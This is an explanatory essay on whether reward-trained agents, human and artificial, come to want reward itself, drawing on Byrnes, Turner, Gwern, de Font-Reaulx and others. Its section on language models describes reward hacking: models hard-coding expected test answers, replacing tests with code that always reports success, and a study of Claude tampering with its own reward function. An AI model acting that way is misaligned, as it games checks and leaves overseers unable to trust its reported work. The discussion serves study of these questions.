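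An agent of this kind can only desire things it can think of. A baby may find sugar rewarding at the first taste, but it can't want sugar before then. It also can't want more activity in its dopamine neurons until it has some idea of what that would be. In the meantime, many other things get credit for the reward. For example, when Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to look at Twitter. After a while, he found himself taking it out without knowing why.

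### Why plans consult the value function

Since the agent's desires can differ from the reward function, her behaviour depends on which of the two she uses to judge a plan. In Byrnes's model, she can compare plans only by her learned estimates, because she can't apply the reward function to a plan she has only imagined. She learns about the reward function by getting rewards, as someone might expect a film to bore him the second time and then find he likes it even more.

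In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that training tends to turn the value function into an approximation of the reward function. The approximation can fail in situations unlike those the agent has learned from, and an agent that invents original plans will often have to judge such situations. The reward can correct a mistaken estimate only after the agent has acted on the plan.

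Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent, and reading neuroscience papers about the drug hasn't changed this. Like the simulated mouse that never presses the lever, he hasn't tried the plan, so it has gained little value for him. This fits the fact that people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

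The brain is a little more complicated than the model, because on Byrnes's account the steering system also reacts to the thought of a plan, such as eating a salty cracker. That reaction depends on what the learned Thought Assessors predict about the plan. If they have learned nothing about cocaine, the thought of taking it gives the steering system nothing to react to, however large the reward from taking it would be.

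Byrnes describes the agent and the demon together as a reward-maximising agent, and the agent alone as one driven by her desires. "Maximising" seems too strong, since the demon can only correct desires for things she has experienced. Still, the description helps explain how Turner and Collman could disagree about the same brain. If a person is only the agent, she is acting on her desires when she refuses the electrode, and nothing has gone wrong. If she is the whole system, she refuses because her desires don't yet reflect a reward she has never had.

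### Why the signal gets little credit

The reward signal would become desirable if the demon gave it enough credit. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he gives some reasons why most of the credit might go elsewhere.

Timing is one reason that learning from reward may not produce a desire for reward. Temporal-difference learning gives credit to things that slightly precede the prediction error, such as a sound that a mouse hears before it gets cheese. The reward signal arrives at the same time as the error, which is too late to get much credit.

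This doesn't protect the agent completely, because a person can think about a reward before she gets it. If she unwraps a chocolate bar while thinking about how good it will feel, that thought comes early enough to be reinforced. The brain also seems to use different intervals for different outcomes. Nausea can put people off whatever they tasted a few hours earlier, presumably because toxic food takes about that long to make them sick.

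Byrnes's other main reason, which he calls "finders keepers", is blocking. Blocking also explains why a rat that already connects a light with food learns nothing about a sound added to the light. A child learns early that eating candy predicts certain reward signals. Years later, she learns that certain neural signals in her brain predict the same rewards. By then, the idea of candy already predicts them well, so the idea of the neural signals has no prediction error left to correct.

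Suppose, for example, that candy brings a reward of 1, and that a person predicts the reward by adding up the values of the ideas she has in mind.

| What she has learned so far | Value of "eating candy" | Value of "signals in my brain" | Error when the reward arrives | Values after many more candies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy already predicts the reward | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both ideas are new | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

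In the first case, "signals in my brain" gains nothing, however often she thinks of it while eating. In the second, the two ideas share the credit. If each gains a quarter of the error every time, both rise to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, approaching 0.5, where together they predict the reward exactly.

Blocking only works as long as the candy and the signals come together, and an electrode would produce the signals without the candy. The first person values using the electrode at 0 and the second at 0.5, although neither has tried it. If the first person tries it and gets a reward of 1, her prediction is wrong by 1, and the idea of the signals starts to gain value.

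Whether people come to desire reward also depends on whether they learn about the reward or its source first. Hardly anyone learns about reward circuitry before learning about candy, but a small child may well notice that candy feels good as soon as she notices that it is sweet. If she learned both at once, she would want candy partly for its own sake and partly for the feeling. That would give her something like the weak wireheading drive that Byrnes thinks almost everyone has, at least if good feelings track the reward signal.

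The earlier idea also has to predict the reward well. Suppose half the candy is fresh and brings a reward of 1.5, while the other half is stale and brings 0.5. The idea "eating candy" predicts 1, which is correct on average but off by 0.5 each time. If the person could somehow sense in advance how strong the signal would be, that would predict the reward exactly, and the prediction errors would gradually shift value from the candy to the signal.

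A critic of Turner made a similar objection about AI, arguing that almost any other goal will differ slightly from reward, so an agent that reasons about reward itself can almost always get slightly more of it. Byrnes replied that a slight advantage need not determine what the agent pursues, because other features of the learning algorithm may favour a different goal. The objection is stronger for an AI system that can work out what the person rating its answers wants to hear than for a human, who can't observe her reward signal directly, let alone in advance.

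Another possible reason, of which Byrnes is less sure, is that credit assignment may favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas. That would make the taste of sugar more likely to get credit than the idea of dopamine, but not obviously more likely than the idea of feeling good.

### Refusing a reward in advance

Collman pointed out that people don't sample their options in a way that would teach them to maximise reward. Byrnes adds that people sometimes deliberately avoid an option. Many people who expect a drug to be highly addictive refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. In the terms of *Reward Function Design*, the drug would score high on their reward function but scores low on their value function, and they act on the value function.

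Some people go further and change the rewards they will get. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Byrnes describes such people as essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their value function.

He counts avoiding addictive drugs as goal misgeneralisation, which puts him closer to Turner's original claim than to Collman's. He knows this sounds odd, since avoiding these drugs is usually wise. He answers that any agent's choices seem good from its own point of view, and that the problem appears when we take the point of view of a programmer who wrote the reward function. This makes sense for an AI system, but for a person we have to imagine a programmer who never existed, which is more or less what Collman objected to.

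People don't resist every change in their desires. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if his taste changed, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. An electrode could make the kind of change he would mind. An agent who understood the demon might therefore try to sabotage it, although she might also come to like it and want to protect it.

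Tomasik (2014) argues that whether an animal or machine will wirehead, or fake its own reward signal, depends on when it evaluates the choice. An agent that judges the plan by its present values will usually refuse, but one that goes by the score it will give itself afterwards will accept, because it can rewrite itself to report the highest possible score.

He illustrates the sort of values he has in mind with a formula in which a parent gives full weight to her own happiness and half weight to that of each child:

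utility = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose that the parent and her two children each have a happiness of 10, which gives her a utility of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. A machine like Nozick's would raise her happiness to 15 and convince her that the children were as happy as she was. In fact, the children would have nobody to look after them, and their happiness would fall to 4 each. She refuses to enter because, given what she now knows and values, her utility would be 15 + 2 + 2 = 19. Once inside, she would believe it was 15 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 30 and have no regrets.

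She would accept if the machine raised her own happiness to 20, because its utility would then be 24 even by her present values. So the argument explains why someone who cares about other things might refuse, but doesn't show that she always will. Tomasik himself calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of AI programs that wireheaded. He also thinks a simple learner could wirehead by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses against a light bulb forever.

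A reader of Byrnes's work described a mathematician who is offered a drug that would make him feel as if he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He would probably refuse the drug, although people happily accept artificial sources of other feelings. If his brain learns from reward, why does he care whether the proof is real?

Byrnes answered that proving the Riemann hypothesis is not an innate reward. The mathematician probably wants to prove it because of innate drives to resolve confusion and to be liked and admired. Whether he would take the drug depends on what it does. If it gave him a false memory of the proof, he would refuse, because he would not be imagining a real discovery or real admiration. If it merely produced the same good feeling, he would think of it as like cocaine and refuse for the same reasons. But if somebody secretly told him the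 proof and let him take the credit, he might be tempted, and Byrnes thinks at least some people would say yes.

This is a plausible but untested guess about what mathematicians would do. The reader thought people's reluctance to take cocaine showed that human desires don't come only from reinforcement learning within a lifetime, and that evolution had made people care about the real world. Byrnes thought it showed that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make anyone want cocaine. Both accounts predict the reluctance, so it isn't enough to show which is right.

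*Reward Function Design* suggests how evolution and learning could work together. If the brain gave a negative reward only when a large spider was in view, a person could close her eyes and feel better, and she would soon learn that spiders are fine as long as she can't see them. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward circuitry generalises from the spider she sees to the spider she believes is there. The negative reward therefore continues when she closes her eyes, and she learns to care about the spider. A reward that depends on beliefs is harder to fake, because a person can't usually choose what to believe. As Tomasik puts it, an animal running from a predator can't easily tell itself that it is relaxing on the beach.

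### Turner's 2022 essay

Later in 2022, in the essay that contains his pizza test, Turner made a general argument against the idea that trained agents pursue reward. In his main example, a person goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in her brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see her friends. Reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If she had been thinking that pizza would activate her reward circuitry, that thought would have become stronger, and with enough repetition she might have come to care about reward for its own sake.

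Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. A person might train a robot to put away trash by pressing a button that sends it a reward. Once the robot understands the button, it could press the button itself, but this would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot could end up doing that instead of putting trash away. If it has learned to care about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thought that people usually refuse to wirehead, or stimulate their own reward circuitry with an electrode, for the same reason. They have learned to care about things like dogs, and they would stop caring about them if they wireheaded.

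Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't single out agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for agents that go to red objects. This is a good argument, but it also applies to Turner's own robot. The same training is compatible with a robot that wants the trash put away and with one that wants the reward. To tell them apart, Turner has to rely on his claim about what the robot was thinking when the reward came.

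He did think that some people value reward for its own sake, and that intelligent learners would generally have a weaker, secondary desire for it. In a footnote, he guessed that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He didn't think pleasure was the same as the prediction error, so although this choice would make most people hedonists about pizza, it wouldn't make them reward optimisers.

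The note that limits the essay to policy-gradient methods matters a good deal for people, because people plan. Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about agents that plan with a model of the world, with exceptions such as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that is defined as a reward maximiser. He guessed that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation consists of searching through options when it makes a decision. People do some of this searching for important decisions and very little when they take out a phone.

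### Whether the essay undercuts the charge of misalignment

The essay also claims that reward functions, in realistic settings, don't represent goals. They only reinforce some ways of thinking.

A few months earlier, Turner had told Collman that a sugar circuit encodes the maximisation of its own activations. If reward functions don't represent goals, the sugar circuit has no such objective, so a girl who declines to have her taste buds stimulated isn't acting against it. The later claim removes the second premise of his argument that people who refuse to wirehead are inner-misaligned.

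The two claims could be compatible if "encodes" is meant only mathematically. Any reward function has an optimal policy, whether or not the function represents a goal, and Turner could define misalignment as any departure from that policy. But then calling the departure a failure would be misleading, and the essay warns against treating the optimal policy as the purpose of training. It advises AI researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to ask instead which ways of thinking a reward will reinforce.

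The qualification "in realistic settings" leaves some room for reward functions that do represent goals. For example, a programmer who writes "1 for a win, −1 for a loss" may want the system to win. The brain's reward function can't represent a programmer's goal in this way, because no programmer wrote it.

By the end of 2022, Turner had made a better argument for Collman's position than Collman himself had. The part of Turner's original claim that still holds is that innate feedback trains people to want other things, which Collman had never denied.

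### Planners that do aim at reward

Other writers think Turner's essay is wrong about the agents that matter most. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has argued that people and large language models do optimise for reward, and that the essay applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. He thinks his objection holds even if the essay's claim is restricted to policy-gradient methods.

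His example is a game with two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple neural network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops training it and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one and gets nothing. Suppose the experimenter instead uses the same method to train a network that has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and swaps the levers from time to time during training. After a swap, this network may pull the wrong lever about five times and then abruptly switch, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A training method that uses no model of the world has therefore produced a network that behaves as though it had one.

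The example shows that the essay's restriction protects its claim less than it seems to, because a simple training method can produce a sophisticated learner. It is weaker evidence that the network wants reward. Turner's pizza test requires offering the network reward without the task, which we can't do in this game because there is nothing else to want. Gwern also accepts that training with a model can produce an agent that doesn't optimise for reward. His general position, that whether an agent optimises for reward depends on the details of the system and its experience, is easier to defend than his blunter statements about people.

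The Go program AlphaGo is a more direct case of planning for reward. Its programmers had given it the rules of Go, including the rule for who has won, so it could search through possible moves and play out some imagined games to the end, where a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. It could therefore apply the reward function to events that hadn't happened, which Byrnes's agent can't do. Unlike AlphaGo, a person deciding whether to try an electrode has no rule that gives the reward her brain would produce in every imagined future.

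Seth Herd, who did neuroscience research on dopamine and decision-making, thinks that people optimise for reward, but badly. Someone considering whether to enter Nozick's machine imagines a few striking outcomes and roughly averages how rewarding each one seems, instead of adding up all the reward she would get there. Her family's suffering is so vivid that it outweighs years of pleasure. Herd expects a more rational person to estimate the total more accurately, and so to come closer to maximising it.

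He and Byrnes both predict that an ordinary person will refuse the machine, but they disagree about what would happen if she thought harder. Suppose the machine offers 1,000 units of reward, her present life offers 100, and she fully believes both figures. The figures should change her mind if she refused because she miscalculated the reward, but she can still refuse if she judges plans by what she has learned to care about.

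A critic of Herd pointed out that many very rational people choose against reward when it conflicts with what they value most. Some may be making a mistake, but it would be hard to show this without assuming that reward is their goal. Herd acknowledged that his case was mainly theoretical and that he knew of no neuroscience that directly answers the question.

Addiction seems to provide better evidence. People get hooked on drugs, apps and websites quite easily, and addicts can be resourceful planners. If a man lies to his family and crosses a city to buy cocaine, he is certainly planning to get something that strongly affects his reward system.

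But addiction usually starts after exposure. A planner that aimed at reward would seek out cocaine as soon as it learned from a reliable source how rewarding the drug was, but most people who know this don't seek it out. Byrnes's model predicts both the indifference beforehand and the craving afterwards, because the value function changes only when the reward arrives. The addict may also want the drug rather than the reward signal it produces. He might well accept a different chemical with the same effect on his neurons, but perhaps only after trying it. And an addict who takes naltrexone is planning to get less reward from the drug, which is hard to explain if reward is all he plans for.

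In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that people get a small reward whenever they imagine a friend or idol admiring them, and that some may do this 10,000 times a day without noticing. He calls it an almost species-wide addiction and thinks it is part of pride. The number is a guess, but if he is right, people frequently produce a reward signal just by thinking, without doing anything to earn it. This is quite close to wireheading, and reward could strengthen the habit without anyone planning to get reward.

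Byrnes doesn't think learned values are always a safeguard. In the same essay, he warns that continued learning tends to make an agent's motivations fit its reward function too well, including the function's errors, and he counts wireheading as a special case. One could limit the learning after a certain point, but then the agent would be stuck with whatever it had learned. So he and Herd might agree about an agent that had tried everything many times, but they would disagree about an agent that has good reasons not to try everything.

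### What language models trained with reward do

Large language models are now the most capable systems trained with RL, and they often find ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the program instead of code that calculates them. People call this "reward hacking", which makes it sound like proof that the models want reward.

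In a later reassessment of his essay, Turner argued that the phrase covers two different things. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores highly. In reward optimisation, the model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum value. He said that people had observed almost entirely specification gaming, and that his essay had made no prediction about it.

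The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, *Reward Function Design* counts it as specification gaming when a model replaces the tests with code that always reports success. But if the reward depends on passing the tests, they are part of the reward function, and replacing them looks rather like overwriting it. The replacement alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to finish the task or to get the reward.

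Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to nudge Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This suggests that training a model on milder kinds of cheating doesn't reliably make it tamper with its reward. But a model could care about reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score best, and Turner acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test for this.

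A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. The phrase "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well", or it may be copied from writing about AI systems. The model may also want reward as a means to something else. It would contradict Turner's claim only if it wanted reward for its own sake.

However, Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022, he thought that a desire for reward could become an agent's main goal only if it developed early in RL training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. But language models are pretrained on text that includes a good deal about reward, so they can have thoughts about reward from the start of RL, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely. He also thinks that models may imitate the reward-seeking AIs described in their training data, and that it would be fairly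 easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward.

The withdrawn argument still applies to people to some extent. Children come to value their friends and interests long before they hear of the brain's reward system, so they learn the idea of reward late, as in Byrnes's candy example. A language model is more like the person who learned about candy and brain signals at the same time.

Turner still predicts that ordinary RL training won't produce a reward optimiser, and he has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show that when a model must choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, it picks the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and do all this without having been trained or told to maximise reward. This is a demanding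 standard, because a model that chose reward only half the time, or never tried to tamper with the signal, would not meet it.

He makes a separate prediction about whether RL itself would produce such behaviour. One way to test this would be to try to reproduce the result with a model that had never read anything about AI, reward hacking or RL. This test would be more relevant to the human case, because a model that seeks reward after reading that AIs do so is little evidence of what reward does to a learner that has never heard of it.

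## Reward as evidence of value

If reward only strengthens some thoughts and weakens others, as Turner came to think, we can't learn from it what people are ultimately trying to achieve. RL theorists settle this question for their own agents by defining them as maximising the expected sum of rewards. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx asks what in a person could correspond to that reward. He thinks it would have to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, because it has to train a baby who knows almost nothing. It would also have to be what the person is trying to get, so that her other aims make sense in terms of it.

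A newborn's brain might recognise a burst of activity at the taste of sugar, but few people would say that their lives aim at such bursts. They might say that their lives aim at something like their children's happiness, which a newborn's brain can't recognise. De Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward.

Turner would presumably drop the second demand. De Font-Reaulx has argued against dropping it, because people never stop learning and so have to weigh what they want now against what they might find out. Suppose a woman has ten dinners left in a city. Her usual restaurant is worth 6 points to her, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8. She loses half a point on average by trying the new one tonight. But if it turns out to be an 8, she gains 2 points at each of the other nine dinners, so the expected gain from finding out is 9 points. To work this out, she needs some quantity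 that her present likings only estimate. The argument shows how such a quantity would be useful, but not that people have one, since a learner with an innate liking for novelty would also try the new restaurant without calculating anything.

### Innate signals or acquired goals

Nativism, one standard solution to the puzzle, identifies reward with innate signals that certain stimuli trigger without any learning. De Font-Reaulx's examples of such stimuli are high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Other things, such as a $20 bill, get their value by predicting these stimuli. Nativism fits temporal-difference learning well, because the algorithm needs a reward signal that responds the same way to the same things from day to day. It also explains how a baby can start learning before she has any goals.

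But if people also aim at the innate signals, then science and love are only ways of getting them, which is a familiar objection to psychological hedonism. The best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. Yet people regard even compulsive scrolling on a phone as something wrong with them, and they can sometimes stop when they think about it. Both objections apply only if people aim at the signals. A nativist who says only that the signals train people can accept that a scientist wants the truth for its own sake.

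The other standard solution is the goal-based view, on which reward is the achievement of goals, including acquired ones. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), start from what they call the reward paradox. Video games award points but the natural world doesn't, so an animal has to work out for itself how good its sensations are, as Barto also argued. Juechems and Summerfield accept that innate circuits do this for needs like hunger. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A theorist can treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, but it is harder to treat a moral conviction that way.

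Their solution extends an old theory of bodily needs. The body has setpoints, such as the right temperature, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to them:

r = d(x, x\*) − d(x′, x\*)

Here x is the animal's present state, x′ its state after the action, x\* the setpoint, and d the distance between two states. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If d is straight-line distance, the animal is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from its setpoint. A unit of water reduces this to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53. If the animal is short only of water, each unit of water brings a reward of 1. This may be why juice looks like the reward itself in experiments on thirsty monkeys, because researchers usually end these experiments once the monkeys are no longer thirsty enough to work.

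Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. Reaching these would be rewarding in the same way as drinking when thirsty.

Some of the best evidence that goals can work like this comes from *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023). In one data set it analysed, 800 people learned by trial and error to choose between two symbols. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points 75 percent of the time and the worse one gave 10 points 25 percent of the time. In other pairs, the odds were the same but the symbols gave 1 point instead of 10. People then chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair and the better symbol from a 1-point pair. The symbol from the 10-point pair was worth more on average (2.5 points versus 0.75), but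 people chose it only 42 percent of the time.

Molinaro and Collins explain this by supposing that people learn from a mixture of the points and a signal that they have reached their goal, which is to do as well as they can with the pair in front of them:

learned reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

The goal signal is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ω (omega) averaged 0.56. In a rough example where 10 points count as 1 and every win is a success, a 1-point win is worth 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.60, and a 10-point win is worth 1. The symbol that gives 1 point three times in four therefore has a learned value of 0.45, and the symbol that gives 10 points one time in four has 0.25. People who learn this way choose the first symbol, although it gives fewer points on average.

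According to a rival theory, people rescale each prize to the range of prizes in its pair, which predicts much the same choices. The goal model fitted best for 34 percent of the players and the rival for 19 percent, while simpler or different models fitted the rest. The goal model also did better in a preregistered experiment and its replication. So reaching a goal probably acts as a teaching signal for many people. But the points still mattered, and picking the winning symbol is very different from the goals people live for.

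De Font-Reaulx's main objection is about where goals come from. A woman who wants to be a doctor wasn't born with that goal. If she learned it, something had to count as success while she was learning, but the goal was supposed to determine what counts as success. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) acknowledge that a theory in which goals determine rewards and rewards determine goals can become "somewhat circular", though they think the circularity might help explain habits and addiction.

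On the goal-based view, people may choose goals partly for their expected benefits, such as a doctor's salary and the comforts it buys, and partly by copying other people. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, studies another influence, the progress people make towards a goal. These explanations are plausible, but we can still ask why comfort or progress counts as good. If the answer is that people are born valuing them, the goal-based view rests on nativism after all.

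### The evidential reading

De Font-Reaulx answers the puzzle by distinguishing the innate signal that trains a person from what she aims at, a quantity he calls basic value. On this evidential reading of reward, the signal is evidence about how much basic value she is getting, and her value function estimates how much will come in the long run. On the constitutive reading, which he takes to be the textbook one, the signal itself is what counts as success.

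He compares reward signals to signals from the eye. The light on a person's retina helps her judge how far away a tree is, but binoculars wouldn't satisfy her if she wanted to be nearer the tree. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he says that rational agents estimate an option's value, as they estimate its weight, rather than determine it, but only the estimate of value moves them to act. Evidence other than reward can also change that estimate. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

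To make this precise, de Font-Reaulx modifies the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an RL problem. In his version, a hidden parameter θ (theta) fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent never sees θ. It receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ and on what has just happened:

P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

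An ideal agent would begin with a degree of belief b(θ) in each possible θ and revise it after each observation by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent's belief in a value of θ increases if that value made the observation likely. To judge a plan, the agent averages the plan's value over all possible θs, weighted by its belief in each. If the true θ is among the possibilities and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, the agent's estimates approach the true values.

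Brains may not do anything so elaborate, so de Font-Reaulx also gives a condition under which ordinary temporal-difference learning reaches the same result. The learner uses the observation in place of the reward:

δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

Its estimates converge if the observation is an unbiased measure of one-step basic value, meaning that it is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

The learner must also keep a separate estimate for each state and visit the states often enough. Errors in the signal then cancel out, so it can sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Standard RL is the special case in which the signal is always exactly right.

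Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel out. Suppose basic value is healthy eating. A salad has a basic value of 2 but gives a signal of 1, and a dessert has a basic value of −1 but gives a signal of 3. The learner will come to value the dessert at 3 and the salad at 1, and eating more of both will never correct this.

Human reward signals probably break the condition often. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolved rewards often go to means as well as ends. If the signal for courtship includes some of the value of the children who might follow, it is too high a measure of courtship's own value. So even on the evidential reading, a person could pursue the wrong things because her reward signals were inaccurate evidence of their basic value.

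### The meal and the drug

Suppose a person eats the same meal three times and gets reward signals of 2, 4 and 3. She then takes a drug once and gets a signal of 10. If the signal is what counts, the drug is better, leaving aside its later effects.

Now suppose she treats each signal as basic value plus a random error. Before trying either, she guessed that each would be worth 1, and she gives this guess as much weight as one signal. Her estimate for the meal is (1 + 2 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 2.5. Her estimate for the drug depends on what she knows about it.

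| How she treats the signal | Meal | Drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As what counts | 3 | 10 | Drug |
| As evidence, without knowing what the drug does to it | 2.5 | (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 | Drug |
| As evidence, knowing that the drug gives a 10 whatever it is worth | 2.5 | 1 | Meal |

In the last row, she ignores the 10 for the same reason that we ignore a thermometer somebody is holding over a match. She can discount it even if she isn't certain that the drug fakes the signal. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. If the drug fakes the signal, she was sure to get a 10, and if it doesn't, she had only a one in twenty chance of a signal that high, so the strength of the signal is itself a reason to suspect it. After one dose, the odds are 20 to 1 that the signal is fake, and her estimate for the drug is about 1.2.

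De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind doesn't wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately misleading itself about what it wants. If people are such agents, someone who refuses a safe electrode isn't inner-misaligned, since the signal was never her objective. But the second row shows that this protection depends on knowledge, since an agent that has never heard of electrodes might mistake one for the best thing in the world.

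In an earlier forum comment, under the name paul dfr, he wrote that an agent unsure whether its signals are accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions. For example, it might hesitate to sell its home for a new life that has felt wonderful for a week, in case later evidence shows that life to be worth less than it seemed.

Addiction is harder to fit into this account. Someone addicted to cocaine usually knows that the drug causes the rush, so he should be in the last row of the table, but he still wants the drug. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. This comparison may help with part of the problem, since an illusion often looks just as convincing once explained. But people rarely act on what they know is an illusion, whereas an addict keeps acting on his craving. At least part of the brain seems to learn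 from the signal regardless of what the person knows about it.

A learner that only applies the temporal-difference formula makes the same changes whether we call its input the reward or an observation of basic value, so its behaviour can't show which reading is right. The two readings differ only when an agent corrects a signal because of what it knows about the signal's cause. Refusing an untried drug isn't good evidence of such a correction, because Byrnes's model explains the refusal just as well. A better test would be to give people the same pleasant drug and tell only half of them that it caused how they felt. If the signal is an observation of value, the people who were told should want the drug less afterwards than the others.

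### What fixes the latent quantity

The evidential reading requires the signals to be evidence of something, but De Font-Reaulx says he isn't committed to the existence of objective values. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates a person's motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can fully explain what Kurt does by how holy he thinks each option is, even if holiness doesn't exist.

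This answer explains Kurt well. If he believes a drug would make him feel holy without making him holy, he will refuse it. But if there is no holiness, the drug's signal is no less accurate than the one he gets from prayer, and the convergence result doesn't apply to him because his estimates have no true θ to approach. In his dissertation, de Font-Reaulx also suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret such signals so that they steer us towards what is really good for us. That would give the estimates a true value to approach, but evolution selects for reproduction, which can conflict with what is good for us.

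Even a real quantity might be impossible to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a mathematical essay, describes an agent that can't observe its reward directly. Suppose two states look exactly alike, and the agent doesn't know which is worth 1 and which is worth 0. It should do opposite things in the two cases, but it can never learn from experience which case it is in.

The essay avoids this problem by considering only rewards that depend on what the agent could observe through some course of action. It proves that for every such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate, although running the experiment may reduce the reward. In its example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and whenever it opens the shutter to look, the machinery ruins them. So Kurt can learn about holiness only if he could observe something that would count for or against it.

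In a 2024 forum post, John Wentworth and David Lorell arrived at a similar theory but proposed a different answer. They began with how people talk about their own values. Someone might say that she thought she wanted something but was disappointed when she tried it. She sounds as if she is correcting a belief, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the reward signal is her evidence.

They imagine a person eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. He enjoys them and concludes that he values them. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When someone tells him that they are healthy, he raises it again, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that his innate aversion to putting insects in his mouth would have made him feel disgusted anyway, so he partly ignores the disgust. Lorell compares this to seeing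 a wet pavement and then learning that the sprinklers were on, which makes rain less likely.

De Font-Reaulx thinks people represent value as something that exists independently of them, like weight. Wentworth and Lorell think people are learning about themselves. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they say that a person's values are real to the extent that they neatly summarise her reward signals. They compare values to a computer-generated object that exists only on a television screen. We can still learn about the object, because the pictures are much easier to predict if we treat them as views of one thing from different sides. If half the screen turns blue, we conclude that the television is faulty, not that the object has changed. They think a person should treat the rush from a drug as the same sort of fault.

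They admit that reward signals might not have a neat summary, in which case people would have no values to learn about. Even if one exists, there may be others. A commenter brought up the salt-deprived rats, which we could describe as coming to value salt or as having always valued a balanced body. The reply was that the better summary is the right one.

That answer seems reasonable for rats, but it weakens the account of drugs. If a man has taken a drug every day for years, "he values the drug" might summarise his signals very well. Another commenter pointed out that some people say they love a drug and don't complain that it interferes with their reward system. He thought the difference was whether a person likes the idea of himself pursuing the drug. If so, whether a signal counts as faulty depends partly on what the person already wants, so the signals alone don't determine his values.

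### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes found the distinction between constitutive and evidential reward confusing when de Font-Reaulx first proposed it. He considers a reward function to be whatever a programmer puts in that place in the algorithm. He cares about what the program will do, and he asked who was supposed to be interpreting the reward. If some algorithms have one kind of reward and others have the other, he wanted to see an example of each.

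De Font-Reaulx classed standard temporal-difference learning as constitutive, because the observed reward is both what the value function predicts and what it learns from. He wasn't aware of any well-known algorithm that fitted the evidential description well, but he thought that programmers could adapt certain Bayesian methods, in which an agent tracks its uncertainty about its environment. He also mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from what the person does.

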